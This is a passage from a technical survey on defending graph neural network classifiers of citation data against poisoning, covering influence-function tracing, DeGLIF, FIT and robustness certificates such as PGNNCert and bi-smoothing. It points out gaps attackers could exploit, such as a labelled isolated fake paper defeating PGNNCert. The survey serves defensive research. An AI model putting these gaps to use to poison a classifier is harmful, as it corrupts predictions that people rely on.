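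Tracing predictions is harder in deeper models. Heo and colleagues tested the earlier graph formula on a four-layer GCN trained on Cora. Its estimates correlated at only 0.09 and 0.14 with the actual changes in two measures of how the network spreads and blends information. Their own method reached correlations of up to 0.95 for single edges, and 0.84 for the effect on validation loss of inserting 100 edges at once. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that is always invertible and also counts the direct effect of changing an edge.

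These figures don't show that the new method predicts retraining, because Heo and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned from its trained weights, using an objective that keeps both the weights and the predictions close to what they were. They compared the older method with a model retrained from its original starting weights. The new method works by editing edges, so it can estimate the effect of an unlabelled fake but not of a labelled fake that has no citations.

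The reason for judging it this way comes from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They deleted random training images of handwritten digits and compared influence estimates with two kinds of retraining on five neural networks:

| Network | Correlation with retraining from the original starting weights | Correlation with constrained fine-tuning |
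|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

A neural network can settle on many different solutions, so retraining it without one example may produce weights far from the old ones. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining has nothing to do with the deleted example. Influence functions instead estimate a small adjustment to the existing weights. Bae and colleagues argue that this estimate is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but they found that the estimate's errors grow as more examples are deleted.

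A rough ranking may be enough for the defender to decide which papers to read, but only retraining can confirm that deleting them corrects the target. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) suggests that even the ranking can fail. In its experiments on poisoned images, every influence score picked out the poisoned examples in one dataset of handwritten digits, but only two versions of TracIn and a score called Grad-Cos did so in a second dataset. These methods compare the gradients of training and test examples without using the Hessian.

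### DeGLIF and wrong labels

A defender who has no target in mind can trace the model's errors on papers with trusted labels instead. Kumar and Hemachandra's DeGLIF does this with a small set of clean nodes, 50 in most of their experiments:

1. It trains a GNN on all the training labels, including the wrong ones.
2. For every training node and every clean node, it estimates how deleting the training node would change the loss on the clean one.
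3. It flags a training node if deleting it should reduce the total loss on the clean nodes by more than a threshold. (Another version counts how many clean nodes should improve.)
4. It gives each flagged node the topic that the model considers most likely apart from its current label, then trains a new GNN.

Kumar and Hemachandra changed between 5% and 50% of the training labels. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other topics. Under pairwise noise, all mislabeled nodes from one topic get the same wrong topic. The table gives test accuracy for an ordinary GCN and then for the version of DeGLIF that sums the losses.

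| Labels changed | Cora, symmetric | Cora, pairwise | Citeseer, symmetric | Citeseer, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.5% → 84.7% | 85.2% → 85.9% | 73.9% → 81.2% | 78.2% → 78.8% |
| 30% | 76.5% → 84.3% | 72.7% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 78.8% | 70.6% → 75.6% |
| 50% | 59.1% → 80.5% | 43.7% → 51.8% | 48.0% → 74.3% | 45.3% → 54.0% |

DeGLIF helps most when many labels are wrong and the errors are scattered. On Cora with 10% symmetric noise, it gave the correct topic to 79% of the wrongly labelled nodes it had detected. With 50% noise, it did so for 58%.

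The same idea works on the ridge example. Suppose the repository has checked two more papers, one identical to $a$ and one identical to $b$, and keeps them out of training. The poisoned model's combined squared error on these two papers is 0.69. Deleting the fake lowers the error to 0.50, while deleting $a$ raises it to 1.93 and deleting $b$ raises it to 1.00. DeGLIF's rule would therefore flag only the fake, without anyone knowing the target. Changing the fake's label to +1 would then restore the target's correct topic.

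A real targeted attack would be much harder to catch. The fake in this example is a third of the training data, so it disturbs every prediction. Kumar and Hemachandra trained on about 1,200 labelled papers from Cora, and even at their lowest noise level about 60 labels were wrong, none of them chosen by an attacker. An attacker who needs only a few false labels, and picks features close to the target's, may hardly affect the loss on 50 clean papers. Lowering the threshold to catch these small effects would flag more genuine papers. Kumar and Hemachandra found that the best thresholds were higher when fewer labels were wrong, and suggest false positives as the reason.

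The fake nodes that MimicLDT injects have no labels to correct. If DeGLIF flagged one of the genuine papers the fakes attach to, it would replace a correct label with a wrong one. This might protect the target, but it would leave the fakes in the graph and could harm other predictions.

### Searching without a suspect

Without a set of clean papers, the defender needs some other reason to suspect a prediction. A reader might notice that a paper on networks is classified under Logic, or the paper's author might complain. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also starts from anomalous predictions and traces them to poisoned training examples, though it isn't designed for graphs.

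*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) addresses the case where the target is unknown. Its method, FIT, looks for exceptionally influential groups of training examples, which can reveal both the target and the poison. FIT also corrects a weakness of ordinary influence scores, which are low for training examples that the model already fits well. A flexible model can fit an injected node's wrong label almost perfectly, so the node has a tiny gradient even though its label changed the target's prediction. The paper reports that the correction often improves influence estimates by a factor of ten or more.

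Applying this approach to the repository would mean tracing every paper's prediction. Pubmed has nearly 20,000 possible targets, and each needs its own $H^{-1} \nabla s_t$. Genuine papers could also cause false alarms, since the prediction for a paper on an obscure subject may depend heavily on the only two or three labelled papers like it.

The time and memory needed depend on both the model and the graph. A GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units has about 23,000 weights, so its full Hessian has more than 500 million entries. Approximate methods avoid storing the matrix, but Kumar and Hemachandra note that these methods can be inaccurate or fail to converge. A larger graph has more nodes to test, and each deletion changes the inputs of labelled nodes nearby. DeGLIF took 68 seconds on Cora, while eight other methods for handling wrong labels took 5 to 25 seconds. On ogbn-arxiv, DeGLIF took 23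 minutes, but five of those eight methods ran out of memory.

One way to save time when tracing a prediction would exclude the nodes the defender needs to find. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) presents a method for computing Shapley values, which average a training node's effect over many subsets of the training data. Some subsets contain only one of several fakes, so these values could reveal an effect that the fakes share. For a GNN, however, the method considers only training nodes that can influence the target through message passing. It selects those within as many hops of the target as the model has layers, or those with the most influence by a PageRank-style measure. Both rules exclude an isolated fake, and they would probably exclude a distant one too.

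No study appears to have tested influence functions on injected nodes, either near the target or far from it. Chen et al. and Heo et al. estimated the effects of changing ordinary nodes and edges, and Kumar and Hemachandra looked for random labelling errors. The closest work is the training-set tracing method in Zhang's thesis. The graphs poisoned by MimicLDT would suit a direct test because the experimenter knows the target, the fake papers and the genuine papers they exploit.

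## Guarantees that hold wherever the injected nodes sit

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as ten injected nodes, can change a given prediction. Unlike influence tracing, it doesn't require someone to already doubt the prediction. The proof bounds the effect of any ten fake papers wherever the attacker attaches them, so a fake on the far side of the graph counts the same as one beside the target. If the proof succeeds, the target keeps its predicted topic, but the proof doesn't identify which papers were fake.

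Useful guarantees of this kind are seldom provable for an ordinary GNN, because one training node can change the weights used in every prediction. The certificates below therefore apply to modified models. Some use a vote among many trained models, and others replace the network with a formula simple enough to solve for the worst attack.

### Splitting the graph and counting votes

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, present PGNNCert, which adapts a voting method from image classification:

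1. A hash function (a fixed rule that turns a paper's index number into a random-looking one) divides the citations among S parts. Every part keeps all the papers, their features and the training labels.
2. The defender trains a separate GNN on each part.
3. Each of the S classifiers votes on the target's topic.
4. The defender compares the winner's lead with the number of classifiers the attacker could have altered.

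In the simpler version, each citation goes into one part, so a fake paper with five citations can alter up to five classifiers. The node-centric version treats each citation as two one-way links and puts all the links that carry messages out of a given paper into the same part. A fake can then send messages in only one part and can only receive them in the others. One fake therefore alters at most one classifier, however many papers it cites and wherever they are. This holds for both training and classifying the target, because the other classifiers don't use the fake's messages in either step.

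Let $n_a$ be the votes for the winning topic and $n_b$ the votes for the runner-up. The prediction can't change as long as the number of altered classifiers is at most

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}[\text{a tie would go to } b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose 60 classifiers vote on the target, with 41 votes for Networks, 15 for Logic and 4 for other topics, and a tie would go to Logic. Then $P = \lfloor 25/2 \rfloor = 12$. In the worst case, each fake turns one vote for Networks into a vote for Logic, so 12 fakes leave Networks ahead 29 to 27, and a 13th creates a tie that goes to Logic. The node-centric version would therefore guarantee the prediction against 12 unlabelled fakes with any text and any number of citations. With the same votes, the simpler version would cover 12 fake citations, enough for only two fakes with five citations each.

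The repository has only the graph after the upload, but the guarantee still applies because Li and colleagues' proof covers deleting unlabelled nodes as well as adding them. If the vote on the received graph is 41 to 15 for Networks and at most 12 of the graph's papers are fake, the same procedure would also have chosen Networks on the clean graph. Networks could still be the wrong topic, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test papers whose predictions are both correct and guaranteed.

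### One labelled fake can change every vote

PGNNCert's guarantee doesn't cover the simplest remote attack, which is to inject labelled nodes into the training set. Li and colleagues specify that, in node classification, injected nodes don't belong to the labelled training set. The proof needs this exclusion because all S classifiers train on every label, so a labelled fake node would add a term to each training loss even if it links to no other node.

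The earlier example with two labelled papers shows how badly this can fail. Suppose none of its papers has any citations. Splitting the citations then changes nothing, so all 60 classifiers are identical and vote for the target's correct topic. PGNNCert would guarantee this prediction against at least 29 unlabelled fakes. But adding the mislabelled, isolated fake from that example makes all 60 classifiers vote for the wrong topic.

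Altered features raise a similar problem. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that every part contains every node, so PGNNCert's guarantee against feature changes applies only to classifying whole graphs. An unlabelled fake's features are still covered, because they can't reach other papers in the parts where the fake sends no messages.

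The obvious fix is to divide the labels among the parts too. If the same hash decides where a fake node's label goes and where the node sends messages, even a labelled fake node alters only one classifier. This seems to follow from a general version of the vote theorem, which Gosch, Chen and colleagues prove. It requires that the part an item goes to doesn't depend on other items an attacker could change. But graphs have few labels. Dividing Cora's usual 140 labels among 60 parts leaves each part about two labels to cover seven topics. When Gosch, Chen and colleagues divided 843 labels among 80 parts on Cora-ML, accuracy without any attack fell from about 79% to about 40%.

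Their own method, ST-GPA, spreads the few known labels within each part along citations and adds a GNN's most confident predictions as extra labels. To guard against changed citations, it also adds artificial edges between papers that the GNN confidently puts in the same class. This typically restores accuracy to between 70% and 80%. On a two-topic version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA guaranteed correct predictions for 66.5% of papers when an attacker could flip 5% of the labels, and for 36.2% at 10%.

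ST-GPA's guarantee covers flipped labels and changed edges among existing papers, and it assumes that the papers and their features are genuine. Extending it to injected nodes would be difficult, because the labels and edges that ST-GPA adds to make up for missing ones could also spread the poison. A fake paper whose text makes every classifier confident could receive an extra label or artificial edges in every part of the graph, and would then alter all the votes.

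### Deleting nodes at random

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate designed for injected nodes. The defender makes many random copies of the graph. In each copy, the defender removes all of a node's edges with probability $p_n$ and separately deletes each edge with probability $p_e$. The defender then trains a model on each copy, leaving out any node that has no edges, and combines the models' predictions by vote.

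If a copy happens to lose all the fakes' edges, its model is the same as one trained on a random copy of the clean graph. For $\rho$ fakes with at most $\tau$ edges each, the probability of this is at least

$$\tilde{p} = \big(p_n + (1 - p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

A fake paper loses all its edges if the random process selects that paper, which happens with probability $p_n$. Otherwise, it loses them all only if each edge is removed, either individually or because the process selects the paper at the other end. The formula does not include the fake paper's distance from the target.

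The proof assumes that the attacker wins every vote from a copy in which any fake edge survives. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of votes for the top two topics on the clean graph. The prediction is safe if

$$\tilde{p}\,(p_A - p_B) > 1 - \tilde{p}$$

With $p_n = 0.9$, $p_e = 0.1$ and ten fake nodes with five edges each, $\tilde{p}$ is 0.68, so the winning topic must lead by at least 47 percentage points. Deleting edges alone would not work, because even with $p_e = 0.9$, all 50 fake edges would disappear in only 0.5% of copies, and no lead is large enough when $\tilde{p}$ is below one half.

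The deletion also removes most of the genuine graph. At the settings above, an average copy keeps about 76 of Cora-ML's 8,416 citations. Each model therefore trains on very little data, like the classifiers that train on a small part of a divided graph.

Lai and colleagues let the attacker choose any features for the fakes but don't mention labels. Their rule for isolated papers should extend the proof to labelled fakes, though they neither claim nor test this. Under that rule, a labelled fake that cites nothing, which can defeat PGNNCert, would never enter training. A labelled fake with citations would drop out of every copy in which it lost them all.

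In the first version ("include"), every model votes on the target, even if the target has lost all its edges in that copy. In the second ("exclude"), the model abstains in that case. The proof for the second version assumes that the attacker at most doubles the target's number of edges. A remote attack always meets this condition because it adds no edges to the target.

The table gives results on Cora-ML. The experiments used different numbers of labels, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

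| Method | Ordinary GCN, no attack | Certified model, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert, node-centric, 60 parts | 73% | 67.5% | 58.8% for 25 fakes |
| Bi-smoothing, include | 81.6% | 57.1% | 31.1% for 10 fakes |
| Bi-smoothing, exclude | 81.6% | 78.4% | 53.3% for 10 fakes |

When Li and colleagues compared the methods with five edges per injected node, node-centric PGNNCert had higher certified accuracy than both versions of bi-smoothing. Its guarantee also holds with certainty, whereas Lai and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 1,000 trained models, so their guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

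The figures for the exclude version need some caution. At the settings used in the table and the calculation above, Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 42.9% for 20 fakes. But with 20 fakes, $\tilde{p}$ is only 0.46. They define $p_A$ so that abstentions count as votes for no topic, so their condition for this version can't hold when $\tilde{p}$ is below one half. If they calculated $p_A$ in some other way, the figure for ten fakes may be too high as well.

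### Solving for the worst poisoning

The kernel classifier described earlier, with its trained coefficients $c_i$ and kernel values $Q_{ti}$, gives the same predictions as a very wide network. This makes it possible to search for the worst poisoning without training a network for each candidate. QPCert, the feature-poisoning certificate from Gosch and colleagues, does so in four steps:

1. It calculates the kernel values on the clean graph.
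2. It works out how far the allowed feature changes could raise or lower each value.
3. It replaces training with a set of equations and inequalities that the trained coefficients must satisfy.
4. It asks a solver for the combination of kernel values and coefficients that most reduces the target's score for its current topic. If the score stays positive, the prediction is safe.

QPCert assumes an attacker who can change the features of existing papers by a limited amount but can't add papers or alter edges or labels. It gives only a lower limit on robustness, because step 2 treats each kernel value separately, so the solver may combine values that no single set of features could produce. Gosch and colleagues found that this limit was fairly tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

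LabelCert, from Sabanayagam and colleagues, handles flipped labels. Flipping labels leaves the kernel values fixed, so the certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network. LabelCert can certify one paper at a time, or calculate how many predictions in a test set stay the same when the attacker must choose one set of flips for all of them.

The second kind of guarantee gives much higher percentages. On a two-topic version of Cora-ML with 20 labels, at least 86.4% of a GCN's test predictions stayed the same under any one label flip, 55.6% under any two and 46.8% under any three. With four flips, the share was still above 40% for the GNNs that Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted, but they couldn't guarantee any individual prediction. An attacker targeting one paper needs only that paper's prediction to change, so the individual certificate is the relevant one here.

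LabelCert's solver has to make three yes-or-no choices for every labelled paper, and the time it needs can grow exponentially. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a much faster method for two-class problems. If the penalty on large weights is strong enough, all the trained coefficients are equal, whatever the labels. The prediction then depends only on the sign of

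$$\sum_{i \in V_L} y_i\, Q_{ti}$$

and the worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to it. Suppose six labelled papers contribute 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, for a total of 1.5. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 0.3, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −0.7. The prediction can therefore survive any one flip but not every pair.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use this kind of calculation to improve the vote method. The plain vote margin assumes that one flipped label can change any classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Counting how many flips each classifier can withstand gives a larger guarantee with fewer parts. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with 50,000 training images, half of the correctly classified test images could withstand 219 flips with 10 parts, compared with 173 flips with 1,000 parts. Using fewer parts should help even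 more on graphs, because each part would keep more labels and citations, but the experiments covered only images.

### What each certificate allows the attacker to do

All of these certificates cover changes made before training. They differ in which changes they allow.

| Certificate | Injected nodes | Features | Edges | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert, node-centric | Yes, if unlabelled | Any, for the fakes | Any number per fake | Not covered |
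| PGNNCert, edge-centric | Yes, if unlabelled | Any, for the fakes | Each fake edge uses up budget | Not covered |
| Bi-smoothing | Yes | Any, for the fakes | Up to a set number per fake | Not mentioned, but the proof seems to extend to them |
| ST-GPA | No | Fixed | Changes among existing nodes | Flips on existing nodes |
| QPCert | No | Limited changes to existing nodes | Fixed | Fixed |
| LabelCert | No | Fixed | Fixed | Flips on existing nodes |

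PGNNCert and bi-smoothing were built to cover attacks like MimicLDT, the remote attack whose fake nodes have no labels. No stated guarantee in the table covers a remote fake node with its own false label, unless the extension of bi-smoothing holds.

LabelCert and ST-GPA deal with false labels but don't cover this case, because an attacker who uploads a new paper has more freedom than one who flips the label on a genuine paper. The genuine paper's text may have little in common with the target's, whereas the attacker can write a fake that resembles the target as closely as necessary.

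### Are the guarantees worth the cost?

A network that ignores citations gives a better guarantee against unlabelled fake nodes than PGNNCert, because no number of them can change its predictions. In Gosch, Chen and colleagues' experiments, such a network classified 74.0% of Cora-ML papers correctly. PGNNCert classified 67.5% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to classify 58.8% correctly against 25 fake nodes. These figures come from separate experiments, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues also tested both models on PGNNCert's data splits, and PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was lower than the citation-free network's on every dataset.

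For attacks after training, Lai and colleagues consider a robust graph model meaningful only if its clean accuracy beats that of a network without edges. Bi-smoothing would probably fail a stricter test that compares certified accuracy, since it reaches only 53.3% for ten fake nodes. ST-GPA passes this stricter test for edge changes, at least up to a point, and QPCert passes an equivalent test. When an attacker could slightly alter a tenth of the unlabelled papers in a two-topic version of Cora-ML, almost all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores citations and so can't be harmed by this attack.

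The budgets are also small compared with the attacks that Zhang tested. MimicLDT used up to 68 fakes on Cora, but a vote of 60 classifiers can tolerate at most 30, even if it is unanimous. Tolerating 68 fakes would take at least 136 classifiers, all in agreement, and tolerating the 1,800 used on ogbn-arxiv would take at least 3,600. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation could be significant for large models, but reply that the classifiers can train in parallel. Parallel training saves time, but the same citations must still be divided among more classifiers. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that when Cora-ML was divided into more than about 50 parts, its papers had virtually no connections left.

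A certificate gives only a minimum, so the models may withstand much larger attacks than the proofs cover. Li and colleagues used an untargeted attack to make 40 changes to Cora-ML, well over the guaranteed 25, and accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. ST-GPA with 800 parts also held up well against an edge attack, but its designers had prepared that attack against a single GCN. They note that nobody has yet worked out how to attack such an ensemble directly, so it is unknown how far the models' actual robustness exceeds the guarantee.

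Graph size limits some methods more than others. LabelCert scales only to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that exact certificates are hard to compute even when the model is fixed, and that the best ones for GNNs in that easier setting also handle only graphs the size of Citeseer. They offer a faster approximation for problems with more than two topics, which often matches the exact answer. ST-GPA's label certificate works on ogbn-arxiv, but its edge certificate takes too much computation on that graph.

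Gosch and colleagues defend QPCert's assumption of small feature changes by arguing that most work on poisoning certificates assumes unrealistically large ones. If an attacker could rewrite every labelled paper without limit, no prediction would be safe, so the certificate could not guarantee any. This defence is reasonable for attacks that alter existing papers, but not for attacks that inject new ones.

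A guarantee that covers only a few fake papers is more useful if the repository limits how many papers could be fake. If moderators had checked every unlabelled paper except the latest 12, and the repository had assigned all the training labels itself, a guarantee against 12 unlabelled fakes would cover everything an attacker could have added. PGNNCert could then certify the 41-to-15 vote above without anyone reading those 12 papers.
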